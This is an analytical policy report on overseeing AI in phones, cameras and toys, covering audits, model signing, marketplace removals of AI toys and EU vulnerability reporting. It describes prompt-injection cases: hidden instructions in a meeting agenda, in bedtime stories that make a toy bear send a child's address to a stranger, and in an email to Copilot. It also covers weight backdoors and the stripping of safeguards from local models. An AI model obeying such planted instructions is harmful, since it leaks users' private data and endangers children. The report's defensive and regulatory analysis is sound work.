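Chung and Badhe propose a way to audit AI built into an operating system. They identify five points where the system can control an assistant: which sources it may read, how it combines them for a task, what it remembers, which tools and outside servers it may use, and how updates change all of this.

In one of their invented examples, an assistant prepares its user for a meeting, and the agenda contains a hidden instruction to email a confidential note to an outsider. Under their rules, text the assistant finds in a document is only data and can't add a recipient to an email. An operating system is well placed to apply this rule because it can record where each piece of text came from. An auditor would check where the instruction came from, what email the assistant proposed, and whether the system blocked it. The auditor would also plant one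 code word in files the assistant may read and another in private mail it may not read, then check whether the second word appears in anything the assistant writes.

Chung and Badhe used public documents to rate four components from 0 to 3 on five kinds of control. The components were Apple's on-device model, Apple's private cloud, Google's AICore, and Microsoft's Recall, which saves snapshots of a computer's screen so the user can search them later. None got a 3 on any kind of control, because a 3 requires proof that the control works, such as tests and protected logs. The documents were too incomplete to rate any of the four on control of tools and outside servers. Chung and Badhe didn't attack any devices, so the ratings don't show how well the controls work.

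Another proposal is to compare devices before and after an update. If the region, settings and task stayed the same, an analyst could spot any server or app that received data for the first time and check whether anyone had reviewed the change. Devices that sent no report would count as missing, not as safe. The comparison would help catch bad updates between laboratory tests, but nobody has tried it on real devices yet, so it is unclear how many problems it would find.

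### Checks before a model reaches the phone

Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, describe a system that checks models before sending them to a device. They built it partly because of an early experiment in which they ran a model with 7 billion parameters on a Samsung phone with 8 gigabytes of memory, and the phone never recovered.

Nexus checks, in order, whether each model's source and licence are acceptable, whether the device has software that can run it, whether it fits in memory with room to spare, and whether there is enough storage. AI agents then rank the models that pass, but can't bring back one that failed. This is close to David C's advice to limit language models with ordinary code.

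Nexus marked 17 combinations of model and device as fitting, and all 17 loaded on emulated devices. Of the 15 it rejected, 14 failed to load. Even if the 17 were independent trials, the true failure rate for combinations marked as fitting could be as high as 16%. More importantly, "safe" here means that the model fits and loads. None of the four checks tests whether the model resists a jailbreak or prompt injection, and Shekar and colleagues leave testing their own agents against prompt injection for future work.

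All the results from a real phone come from a single POCO F6. A small model on this phone and an identical copy on a server were either both right or both wrong on 171 of 180 exam and programming questions. The two processors do the same arithmetic in a slightly different order, which can change a borderline answer. A laboratory that tests a model on a server therefore gets a good idea of how it behaves on a phone, but an attack that narrowly fails on the server might work on the phone.

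The way Nexus collected these results may be its most useful part for an overseer. Its server sends a list of prompts to a phone, which runs them on its own copy of the model and reports the answers. A platform owner could send attacks the same way to test the installed, rounded model after every update. Phone owners would have to agree to this, particularly because the test phone's battery reached 43 °C during the long test.

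### Scanning and signing models

A camera maker that uses an open model usually downloads it from a public repository, a website where anyone can publish models. Malware scans and file formats that hold only numbers reduce the risk of malicious code. But neither reveals a backdoor in a model's weights, because the backdoor is also made up of numbers.

Signing, by contrast, lets anyone check that a file came from the developer and hasn't been changed since it was signed. The developer signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key.

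Nexus uses a simpler check. It downloads a specific version of each model from Hugging Face, a large model repository, and deletes the file if its hash doesn't match the published one. This catches damaged or swapped files. But if an attacker has taken over the developer's account, someone downloading the model for the first time may get a fake file with a matching hash. A signature would reveal the swap if the developer kept the secret key outside that account.

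An attacker can also sign a model he has poisoned, so a valid signature is useful only if the signer is trustworthy. Rounding a model changes its weights, so the developer's signature no longer matches. The camera maker can check the original, round it in-house, sign the result, and have the camera verify that signature before loading the model. If the maker instead downloads a copy rounded by a stranger, a signature proves only that the stranger published it.

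If a repository discovers that a model is malicious, it can take down the model's page but can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. It could warn those people if it kept a record of who downloaded the model. The warning would be useful only to makers that know which of their products contain the model.

### What happened after OpenAI suspended FoloToy

The supplier of a rented model, unlike a repository, can cut off products that people already own. OpenAI did this to the talking bear Kumma soon after PIRG published its findings on 13 November 2025, when it suspended the bear's maker, FoloToy, "for violating our policies", as a spokesperson told Gizmodo. By 29 November the bear was on sale again, according to The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025).

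FoloToy said it had carried out a company-wide safety audit during the suspension. KnowTechie's *OpenAI lets the problematic AI teddy bear back in* reports that the bear moved from GPT-4o to two GPT-5.1 models, although Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website still advertised GPT-4o. When PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or talked about sexual fetishes, according to Briefly's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The suspension therefore seems to have led to a safer bear, whether because of the audit, a newer model or the bad publicity. But FoloToy carried out its own audit, and PIRG did the follow-up testing.

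OpenAI was less successful with other toys. That same month, Futurism found a bear from the brand Ebloma on Amazon that the seller described as "built with ChatGPT". In March 2026 PIRG identified more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG also built imitation teddy bear chatbots on three large AI platforms in under 15 minutes.

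OpenAI may not know which toys use its models. When PIRG criticised a toy from the company Alilo, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no requests from the company's web domain. It was investigating whether Alilo reached the model some other way. A toy maker might buy access through a middleman that serves many companies, and cutting off the middleman would disable all those companies' products.

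Suppliers could fix some of this by asking every customer what it is building and requiring middlemen to do the same. They have little financial reason to, because they earn money from each request and a longer sign-up form may drive customers to a competitor. Even a diligent supplier would have missed Bondu's open administration panel.

### Does local AI escape control altogether?

The developer of an open model cannot switch off the copies running in other companies' products. It could claim that a toy company had broken the model's licence, and a court might stop the company from selling more talking bears, but the bears already sold would keep working.

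Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer, argues more broadly in *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025) that most plans for governing AI assume a provider sits between the model and its users and can watch requests, refuse some of them and obey a regulator. No provider does this for a model that runs on a person's own computer. Users can remove the safeguards by retraining the model or rewriting its instructions, and a regulator may never learn that the model exists. Sokhansanj also argues that local models are catching up with cloud models in ability, with the best only a few months behind the leading cloud models in mid-2025.

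The argument is convincing when applied to a criminal with a powerful laptop, but much weaker for consumer products. An inspector can trace a company that sells 200,000 toys through its brand, its importer or its page in an online shop, and can buy one of the toys. Choosing an open model frees the company from the model developer's control, but product law still applies. The comparison with cloud models also included open models with up to 70 billion parameters, which are far too large for a toy.

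Sokhansanj doesn't want to abolish local AI, which protects privacy and keeps working if a supplier raises its prices or closes. One remedy Sokhansanj proposes is a safe runtime, in which the software that runs the model enforces limits on it. This may work better in products than on the personal computers for which Sokhansanj proposes it, because most owners of a door camera can't get around the limits by installing different software, as a hobbyist can.

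### The bunny that came back

In November 2026 Mortimer reported that a plush bunny sold under the name Luocute on Amazon's British site and eBay had given sexual replies in a test by Alliance 4 Children, a British campaign group. The group had an adult talk to the bunny as a young child would. Nobody had hacked it, so this was a safety failure rather than a security failure. Amazon began removing the bunny after Mortimer's newspaper asked about it, and the British government opened an investigation.

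After 48 hours the bunny was back on Amazon under a different seller, according to Bot Mutiny's *Child Safety Groups Urge Amazon, eBay to Stop AI Toys* (2026), which relays a report in the Guardian. Amazon then removed the second listing as well. More than 150 groups and experts wrote to Amazon and eBay on 23 November, asking them to stop selling AI toys until someone had shown that they were safe. By 4 December both companies had acted:

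| Retailer | What it does about children's AI toys | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Has removed many of them; brands need approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements | Removals in the US and Canada |
| eBay | Bans those that connect to a companion chatbot | Worldwide |
| Walmart | Says it blocks AI or internet-connected toys that don't meet its certification requirements | In its shops and online |

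*Breaking News* (Verghese, 2026) makes clear that Amazon's removals don't extend to Britain, where the bunny was on sale. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) quotes a campaigner who found that a few toys had "slipped through the cracks". eBay's wording may leave a larger gap, because it covers toys "that connect to a companion AI chatbot" (Faisal, 2026, *eBay Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Children Worldwide*). A seller could argue that a bear with a small model in its own memory doesn't connect to anything.

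Online marketplaces struggle even with dangers understood for decades. The Australian consumer group Choice bought 22 products for children aged three and under from such sites and found serious safety failures in six (*Toy safety failures from Temu, AliExpress, eBay and Amazon*). A laboratory can test a toy for loose parts in an afternoon and the result stays valid, but a marketplace checking a talking toy's security would have to repeat the test after updates. To stop a rejected toy from returning under another name, the marketplace would also have to recognise the product and not just the seller, perhaps by the app the toy uses.

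Retailers could also help families who already own a toy, because an online shop has the name and address of every buyer, and the maker may not. The campaigners asked for refunds in their letter, but a shop could also warn buyers about a security flaw or tell them to install an update.

### Private interests

A platform owner judges its own AI model as well as other companies' apps. If it gives its own assistant access to every message on the phone but refuses a competitor's assistant the same access, it can cite security as the reason. This may be true, since each extra app with access gives attackers another way in. Outsiders can't easily tell, because the platform owner also decides what evidence to publish.

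Even honest people can find it hard to judge their employer's product. In a trial of Chung and Badhe's method, one of them and a colleague from Google separately rated the same four components. They agreed on 19 of 20 ratings but differed on accountability for Google's AICore. The author gave it a 1, while the colleague thought the evidence didn't support a rating. The final version adopts the colleague's stricter view.

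Model suppliers and retailers have similar conflicts of interest. OpenAI said it decided to stop supplying Cursor because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. Musk also owns a competitor of OpenAI, so the decision could be both justified and good for OpenAI's business. Amazon will now decide which talking toys may appear in its shop, and it sells its own talking speakers for children.

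A regulator with the same power would normally have to publish its rules, give reasons for a refusal and defend them in court. Amazon hasn't explained how it will approve AI toys. It could also drop the requirement after Christmas without anyone's permission.

For now, these companies act mostly in response to bad publicity, which some problems attract more than others. A recording of a toy rabbit saying something sexual to a supposed toddler is easier to understand and remember than a report of an open database. US senators revealed in February that the replies Miko's toys gave children had been exposed, but Amazon was still selling Miko's products when it removed AI toys in December. By then, according to Miko, PIRG had praised its robot for having the most consistent safeguards.

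## Who should collect and share reports of flaws?

A toy maker that discovers an attack on the language model in its toys can repair those toys, but it can't warn the other companies whose products contain the same model, because it doesn't know who they are. Those companies may have noticed nothing, since each sees only its own products.

Suppose an attack works on 20 products that share a model, and each maker independently has a 10% chance of noticing it. On average, two makers would notice and 18 products would stay exposed. If the makers that noticed told a central body, which then warned the rest, there would be an 88% chance that all 20 heard of the attack. The central body would need to know which products contain the model and keep the details of the attack from other attackers.

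### Europe's reporting duty

Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report two kinds of event. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, a flaw for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious person has used it without the system owner's permission. The other is a severe incident, such as a break-in at the servers that send out a toy's updates. The European Union sets three deadlines:

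- Within 24 hours of learning of the event, the maker sends an early warning.
- Within 72 hours of learning of it, the maker sends a fuller notification with a first assessment.
- The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or another protective measure becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due one month after the 72-hour notification.

The reporting duty also covers products that were on sale before it began. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it continues after the support period ends, so the maker of a toy bear must still report an attack on it even when the company no longer has to fix the flaw.

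But the reporting deadline is counted only from when the maker learns of the attack. A company whose toys send it no records may never learn of an attack, and so have nothing to report. Doc McConnell, a former US cybersecurity official who now works for the security company Finite State, thinks the biggest obstacle is that many makers know too little about the components in their own products (The IT Nerd's *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (2026)). Finite State sells help with this problem, but McConnell's point fits what toy makers have so far shown they know.

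The duty also does not cover most of the flaws researchers find. Only well-meaning researchers are known to have used Bondu's open administration panel, so the flaw would not have counted as an actively exploited vulnerability, though a lawyer might argue that it was a severe incident. RSAC saw no criminal use of its attack on Apple's model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, plans to accept voluntary reports of such flaws later. For now, a researcher has to contact a national team directly.

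### The route of a report

Makers file their reports on a website that ENISA runs, and each report goes first to one national response team, a group of government specialists who handle cyberattacks. The maker has to choose the team, and ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the right one is normally in the country where the company makes most of its decisions about product security. A company with no office in the EU goes by the country of its official representative or, if it has none, that of its importer, then its distributor and finally its users. A small toy company with 24 hours to act could easily pick the wrong country, and it may then have to file again.

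The first team passes the report to the teams in other EU countries where the product is on sale, and ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time. National teams also share some of the information with market surveillance authorities, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*. A report about a bear could therefore lead to an inspection. This helps enforcement, but it gives makers who fear an inspection a reason not to look hard for attacks.

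The first version of the platform works only in English, and Markovic (2026) points out in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that somebody has to type each notification into a web form.

There seem to be no public figures on how many reports have arrived. In October ENISA added advice for companies that had filed a report by mistake or were wondering why the agency had contacted them after they filed. This suggests that makers are using the platform. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028.

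### When a national team may wait

A national team doesn't always have to pass a report on at once. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) allows a delay if sharing would do more harm than good and limits on who may read the report wouldn't solve the problem. One of four further conditions must also hold:

- The maker expects to have an effective protective measure ready within 72 hours.
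- The report contains enough detail for someone to build an attack from it.
- The other teams can protect people with only part of the report.
- The first team is acting as a go-between in a coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it after a fix or an agreed delay.

A team that withholds a report under the first condition has to share it if the promised measure doesn't arrive within 72 hours. A team can also withhold a report from a colleague in another country whose systems have been hacked or who seems unable to keep information confidential.

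The European Commission expects a report to rarely give unskilled attackers everything they need. With language models this could be common, because the whole attack may be one sentence that anyone can read aloud to a toy. The teams might then hear last about the attacks that are easiest to copy. A sensible team would use the third condition and describe the attack without quoting the sentence.

### A flaw in a bear's model

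Suppose a talking bear runs on a small open model that follows instructions hidden in bedtime stories, which parents download from a website. A criminal posts stories that make the bear ask for a child's address and send the answer to a stranger. A parent notices and gives the bear's maker a recording.

The bear's maker has to report the attack, because the bear is its product. The model's developer doesn't have to report it just because its model is inside the bear. Other companies that use the model don't have to report it either, unless an attacker exploits the flaw in their own products. The developer and these companies may report it voluntarily, once the platform has a form for that.

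The bear's maker must also tell whoever maintains the model about the flaw, but Addleshaw Goddard lists exceptions. The maker is exempt if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows, if the model no longer has a maintainer, or if the maker no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes. A toy company that downloaded a model two years ago, fine-tuned it and never took another version could plausibly use the last exception. The developer would then not hear about the flaw, although its model might be in hundreds of other products.

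Even a developer that hears of the flaw can't contact users it doesn't know. ENISA or a national team would have the same difficulty. No authority collects makers' lists of software components in a form that lets anyone search for a particular model. Such an index would be more useful here than a shorter deadline.

### What counts as a fix

A programmer can often remove a flaw from ordinary software completely, but retraining a language model usually just makes an attack less likely to work. If retraining cut the success rate of the hidden instructions from 40% to 2%, a criminal who tried once on each of 200,000 bears would still succeed about 4,000 times, down from 80,000. Someone who could keep trying on a single bear would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 35 attempts.

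The retrained model probably starts the 14-day deadline for the final report, because the law accepts a measure that reduces the risk. The European Commission's examples of an effective measure include advice to users, so a message telling parents to stop downloading stories might also count. A national team that reads only "update available" could easily conclude that the problem is solved, so the final report should give the success rate before and after the update, along with the number and kind of attempts used to calculate each rate.

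As with the camera's lock, ordinary code may be a better fix. It could stop the bear from sending a child's answers, including the address, to strangers.

A criminal may also reword the instructions after the update. It is then unclear whether the maker has a new vulnerability to report or the same one. If every new wording counted as a new flaw, a toy company could spend its time filing reports, but if none did, one report could cover years of different attacks.

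### Does a model flaw get a number?

Companies usually learn about flaws in other people's software from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) catalogue, which the non-profit MITRE runs with American government money. Each flaw gets a number, and scanning tools check whether a company uses the affected software. ENISA can also assign CVE numbers, and it adds publicly known flaws to its European database with the maker's agreement.

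Prompt injection can get a CVE number when it causes a security failure in a particular product. In 2025 researchers showed that instructions hidden in an email could make Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot, leak a company's data. The flaw was numbered CVE-2025-32711, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. The flaw that makes the bear send out addresses would have a similar claim to a number.

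A numbered vulnerability entry is less clearly useful for the model itself. If the entry described a weakness that every language model shares, it would give a toy maker almost no useful information. An entry for a backdoor in a particular file of weights would be more useful, since it could identify the file by its hash and link to a clean replacement. But a scanner looking for that hash would miss a rounded or fine-tuned copy in a toy bear. Makers could reduce this problem by recording which original model they used and how they changed it.

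An organization can also warn companies about a flaw that has no simple fix. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle shared flaws, published a note about two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies. Similar notes could work for small models, although far more companies would need to read them.

The catalogue could also lose its funding. MITRE's contract to run it nearly ran out in April 2025, and the US government extended the contract at the last moment.

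### The PHP emergency

PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites, needed emergency repairs in October 2026. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* recounts that researchers at the security firm Calif used the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model to find a critical flaw in PHP, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. The flaws could let an outsider run code on a website's server. OpenAI, PHP's maintainers and several security companies worked on repairs and temporary protections for two months before telling the public.

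Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, explains that the PHP flaws were due to be announced on Thursday 22 October, but an anonymous post about them appeared on the 20th. Screenshots kept spreading after the post was removed. The security company watchTowr then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and PHP released the fixes a day early. Daubois found that the rumours were right about how serious the flaws were but wrong about most of the details, and that they left out the temporary measure that would have helped.

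The PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, of breaking the agreement (Gooding, 2026, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*). Chainguard had shipped the repairs early. Doing so protects its customers but can help attackers find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Chainguard's chief executive said that reports of attacks justified the decision. *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argues that those reports are unconvincing.

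Amazon recorded one attempt to use the flaws four days before the repairs came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). OpenAI's claim that AI found the flaws before attackers did can still be true, since Calif found them in August. But the secrecy may not have kept every attacker out until the repairs were ready.

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution, and Whittaker (2026) concluded in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacking had largely been averted. Two months of preparation probably helped, though nobody can know how the release would have gone without it.

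Small-model makers should worry more about how hard it can be for companies to tell whether a flaw affects them. InfoQ reports that people who run websites spent the day of the release working out whether they used PHP at all. Many of them manage servers for a living, and a toy company whose supplier chose the model would find it harder to work out what its products use.

The other part began in 2024, when an audit found signs of one of the flaws. According to Greig (2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*), PHP's security team couldn't agree on a repair. Each option seemed likely to break something, nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a system, and the few developers who understood that part of PHP were busy. Work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation had the warning it needed but lacked the people to act on it. It has since asked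 companies that depend on PHP to pay for its security work (Constantin, 2026, *A structural failure*).

Europe's new platform was of little use before the attacks began, because makers only have to report flaws that somebody has exploited and the form for voluntary reports doesn't exist yet. The PHP Foundation would probably count as an open-source steward, and stewards have no reporting duty until 11 December 2027. So the coordination depended on an AI company that chose to lead it. No company seems likely to organise two months of work for a free model found mainly in cheap toys.

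### A store of unrepaired flaws

While the EU was debating the Cyber Resilience Act, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that a government database of unrepaired flaws would attract hackers and spies. Hackers have broken into similar databases. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had read secret reports in its bug database and probably used one to attack Firefox users. In 2024 hackers broke into a US government system that held security assessments of chemical facilities, although officials found no evidence that they had taken any data.

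Each additional recipient of a report adds some risk of a break-in. If 27 national teams and ENISA all held the same reports, and each independently had a 1% chance of a serious break-in during a year, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 25%. The real figure could be much higher or lower.

The platform has some protection against this. Makers don't need to include a working attack, and at least one attacker already knows each exploited flaw, so a thief would learn less than from a list of flaws that no attacker had found. In particularly exceptional circumstances, a maker can also keep most of the 72-hour notification from ENISA until the national team releases it. National teams and makers helped test the platform before it opened, and the security company AISLE used AI to review its code (AISLE, 2026). If intruders get in, national teams can stop sharing reports through the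 platform until it is secure again.

Voluntary reports will make the database more valuable to thieves, because they will include flaws that no criminal has found yet. ENISA could ask researchers to describe what a flaw allows and which products it affects, but to leave the working attack (which may be a single sentence for a language model) out of the database and share it only with the people repairing the flaw.

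### Agencies in Britain and the United States

Neither Britain nor the United States requires makers of consumer products in general to report exploited flaws. The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, pays for the CVE catalogue and keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are using, which federal agencies must fix by set dates. CISA published an alert about PHP on the day of the release. Toy makers don't have to act on these warnings. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helps with serious attacks and gives advice, including David C's guidance on prompt injection, which applies to toys as much as to banks. It doesn't inspect toys or order recalls.

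Both countries have also set up AI institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which mainly test the most advanced models, often by agreement with the developers. They look for abilities that could help someone carry out a major cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A model small enough for a toy will rarely interest them for those reasons. Neither institute can order a company to repair a product.

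Their methods could still be useful for small models. The British institute has worked on some small models, in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments. In 2025 the American centre tested how easily hidden instructions could hijack assistants built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Either body could write a shared test for small models, or help a cyber agency judge whether a reported weakness is serious, without taking responsibility for every consumer product.

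### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary agreement with President Trump at the White House (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their most advanced models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee all of this. They will also meet regularly to agree on safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

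The audits promised in the accord are for the companies' most advanced models, not the small models that Google and Meta publish and other companies build into products such as door cameras or toys. Apple, whose small model runs on its customers' phones, did not sign the accord, and neither did Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models, or any toy or camera maker. An auditor might well find a weakness in a large model that a smaller one has inherited through distillation. Nothing in Mascellino's account of the accord would oblige the developer to tell the companies that use the smaller model in their products.

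## Does external oversight make consumer devices more secure?

The White House accord depends on AI companies keeping a voluntary promise. Britain took the same approach with makers of connected devices in 2018, then abandoned it and replaced it with a law that took effect in April 2024. That makes Britain a good place to study the effects of outside rules. Researchers have counted fairly carefully what makers published before and after the law, but there is much less evidence on whether the devices became harder to attack.

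### Three makers out of 170

In October 2018 the British government published a code of practice with 13 guidelines for connected consumer products. It asked makers to start with the three that later became law, which cover passwords, reports of flaws and security updates. According to DCMS's *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2021), an official assessment of the options, the government had always preferred to let the market solve the problem. But only about three of the 170 makers that officials counted (1.8%) had publicly committed to the code.

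Some companies may have followed the code without announcing it. In the survey for RSM's *Evidencing the cost of the UK Government's proposed regulatory interventions* (2020), 12 of 16 makers said they had a policy for handling reports of flaws. Only one of 17 still sold anything with a default password, but just four of 17 published update periods for all their products.

The surveyed companies were probably better than average, because they had agreed to answer questions from the government's consultants and included some of the largest firms in the market. *The State of Vulnerability Disclosure Usage in Global Consumer IoT in 2025* (Panesar, Neve and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18.9% of makers had a way for people to report flaws in 2020, compared with 75% in the survey. Panesar, Neve and colleagues work for the security consultancy Copper Horse, which checks makers' websites instead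 of asking the makers.

### Before and after the law

Every year, Copper Horse's researchers list the makers of best-selling connected products in online shops around the world and count how many have a way for people to report a security flaw. The 2025 list had 491 makers. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry group, publishes the results.

| 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
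|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7% | 13.3% | 18.9% | 21.6% | 27.1% | 24.0% | 35.6% | 40.5% |

The share was already rising by about 4.4 percentage points a year between 2018 and 2022, before the law took effect in 2024. At that pace it would have reached 40.2% in 2025, almost exactly the real figure. The biggest increase came in 2024, but part of it reversed a fall in 2023, when the researchers added many new makers to the list.

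Changes to the list of makers don't explain the rise in 2025. Among makers already on the list, 24 gained a policy and five lost one, while only 16 of the 68 newcomers had one. Laws in other countries might explain some of the rise, since Australia and the EU had adopted similar requirements that were about to take effect.

A narrower measure gives better evidence that the British law had an effect. The law also requires makers to say when a person who reports a flaw will hear back, which few companies would otherwise think of publishing. The share of makers with both a policy and such a timetable more than doubled in 2024, then rose from 21% to 28% in 2025. Some of the new policies name the British law. So the law probably changed what some companies published, even if the main figure hardly shows it.

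Panesar and colleagues also checked the makers of popular products in particular shops. Between 2024 and 2025, the share with a policy rose from 73% to 86% in British shops and from 45% to just over 77% in American ones, although the United States has no equivalent national law. The larger rise in American shops is weak evidence against the British law, because both reports came out after the law took effect and so miss any early improvement. The researchers also limited each shop to 15 makers in 2025. Walmart's list had 29 the year before, and the shorter list may have left out more obscure brands. American shoppers may also have benefited from the British law, since a maker that writes a policy for Britain can use the same web page everywhere.

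### Many breaches and no published penalties

Just before the law took effect, many makers weren't ready. DSIT's *Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024) identified 394 makers, but only 33 took part in its survey. Of those 33, 58% had a public contact for security reports and 27% stated update periods for all their products. Some of the others declined because they feared the consequences of admitting that they didn't comply. The study also checked public information on 70 companies and found a contact for only about a third.

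The testing company SafeShark checked 124 products within days of the law's start and found that 92 (74%) failed the requirements, according to Advanced Television's *Huge non-compliant rates in connected devices* (2024). The consumer organisation Which? looked only at update periods and got a better result. Its *How long will your smart tech last?* reports that 59% of 128 brands had a clear policy, 18% an unclear one, and 23% none that Which? could find. Before the law, 58% of brands had not answered, had refused to comment or had no policy, according to Which?'s *Big brands leave consumers in the dark over smart product updates*. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because in the later check Which? also searched the websites of brands that didn't reply.

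Even full compliance wouldn't guarantee long support. Bosch and Miele promised ten years of updates for their smart tumble dryers and Beko promised one, and the law allows both.

Compliance was worst among sellers that are hard to trace. *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech* reports that Which? checked 282 listings and judged that 248 (88%) broke the rule on update periods. Most of these products had no brand, and so no company website on which to publish a policy.

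The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), assessed over 100 connected products in the year to March 2026 and checked the policies of more than 200 makers. It described how it handles breaches but didn't say how many it had found. DSIT's researchers had listed 1,024 products, so 100 assessments would cover about a tenth of that incomplete list.

Nobody seems to have paid a fine that year. OPSS published no penalty or formal notice under this law between April and September 2025, and its next list, which runs to March 2026, contains none either. OPSS had said in its *Regulations* that its approach would be "pragmatic and proportionate" and allow for how new the law was.

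The same office has been much stricter with makers of toughened glass. It made surprise inspections of 28 British manufacturers, found faulty paperwork at every one, and issued nine notices that stopped sales. By the time it reported on the case, the companies had dealt with 90% of the serious problems. It hasn't yet published anything similar for connected devices, so we can't tell from the British experience how well strict enforcement of device security would work. The regulations that DSIT (2023) issued require the government to publish its first review of the rules by April 2029.

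### Do labels change what people buy?

People say they trust outside checks. RSM's survey of 5,421 British adults included 690 who had no plans to buy a smart device and were worried about security, privacy or quality. Of these, 28% said independent certification would encourage them to buy one, and 19% said a maker's own assurance would.

People can say in a survey that they would choose a more secure product without having to pay for one. When DCMS estimated the benefits of a security label, it assumed that 10% of buyers would switch to a labelled product in the first year and 19% in the tenth. It took these figures from research on food labels, and shoppers may respond less to security labels.

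Choice experiments come closer to a real purchase. In a British experiment published in 2020, Shane Johnson and colleagues asked people to choose between imaginary devices with different prices, features and security labels. Labels made people more likely to choose a device and willing to pay more for it, but participants didn't actually buy anything.

A 2023 study by Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues gave 180 people recruited online a financial reason to answer honestly. Participants were willing to pay more for better security and privacy. They valued cloud storage that didn't identify them most and multifactor authentication least, mainly because it is inconvenient to use. A security engineer might well reverse that order. Labels could therefore encourage manufacturers to add protections that customers like, but do little to encourage those that stop the most attacks.

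An older experiment involved real purchases, although it concerned the privacy practices of online shops. Janice Tsai and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who could see privacy ratings paid about 60 cents more, on purchases of roughly $15, to buy from a shop with a better rating. The toy maker in the earlier example needed only 35 cents more per toy to pay for testing. But the ratings appeared next to the search results, whereas a parent buying a Christmas present may never scan the code on a box. Shops' sales figures from before and after a label appeared would be more convincing than any of these experiments.

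### Cyber Essentials and careful companies

Cyber Essentials is a British scheme that certifies organisations, not products, for basic protections such as firewalls and prompt updates. The government says that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims for cyber incidents. If certifying toys had a similar effect, that would largely settle whether external oversight makes them more secure.

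But careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, and they would probably have fewer incidents without one. Suppose that 500 careful companies each have a 1% chance of making a claim in a year, that 500 careless ones have a 10% chance, and that certification has no effect at all. If 80% of the careful companies and 5% of the careless ones get a certificate, the figures look like this:

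| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful companies | 400 | 100 |
| Careless companies | 25 | 475 |
| Expected claims | 6.5 | 48.5 |
| Claims per 100 companies | 1.5 | 8.4 |

Companies certified under Cyber Essentials make 82% fewer insurance claims, but this figure doesn't show how much of the difference is due to the certificate. The scheme's protections are probably still worth having. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 known vulnerabilities and concluded that the protections would stop or limit attacks through nearly all of them. A government could measure the certificate's effect by offering free certification to a randomly chosen half of the small companies that want it and comparing their claims with those of the other half.

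### Are the devices harder to attack?

Most of the British figures measure paperwork rather than the security of devices. The barbecue maker Weber is one of the companies that seem to have adopted a policy for reporting flaws because of laws like Britain's. Panesar and colleagues found that Weber handled only 33% of reports within the times recommended by HackerOne, which runs its reporting system. Tefal printed the address of its policy in product manuals, but by 2025 the page no longer loaded. A working contact doesn't guarantee that a device is secure, but it does help. Bondu could close its open panel within minutes only because the researchers managed to reach its chief executive.

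The British government did not measure the law's effect on attacks before adopting it. DCMS estimated a net benefit of £6.8 billion over ten years by assuming that the law's three requirements would halve cyber crime against users of these products. The department later dropped this estimate and instead calculated how much harm the law would have to prevent to cover its costs. The Regulatory Policy Committee welcomed the new approach as more robust in *Regulation of consumer connectable product cyber security* (2023).

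An experiment with an internet provider offers better evidence that an outsider can make devices more secure. Orçun Çetin and colleagues (2019) studied 220 customers whose devices were infected with Mirai. The provider quarantined some customers by blocking most of their internet access until they dealt with the infection, sent others only an email, and told the rest nothing. Within two weeks, 92% of the infections in the quarantined group were gone. The emails had no visible effect. In the comparison groups, 58% to 74% of infections disappeared without any warning, so quarantine accounted for 18 to 34 percentage points of the improvement. The effect is substantial, but the provider cleaned up devices that attackers had already taken over and did not get manufacturers to build more secure ones.

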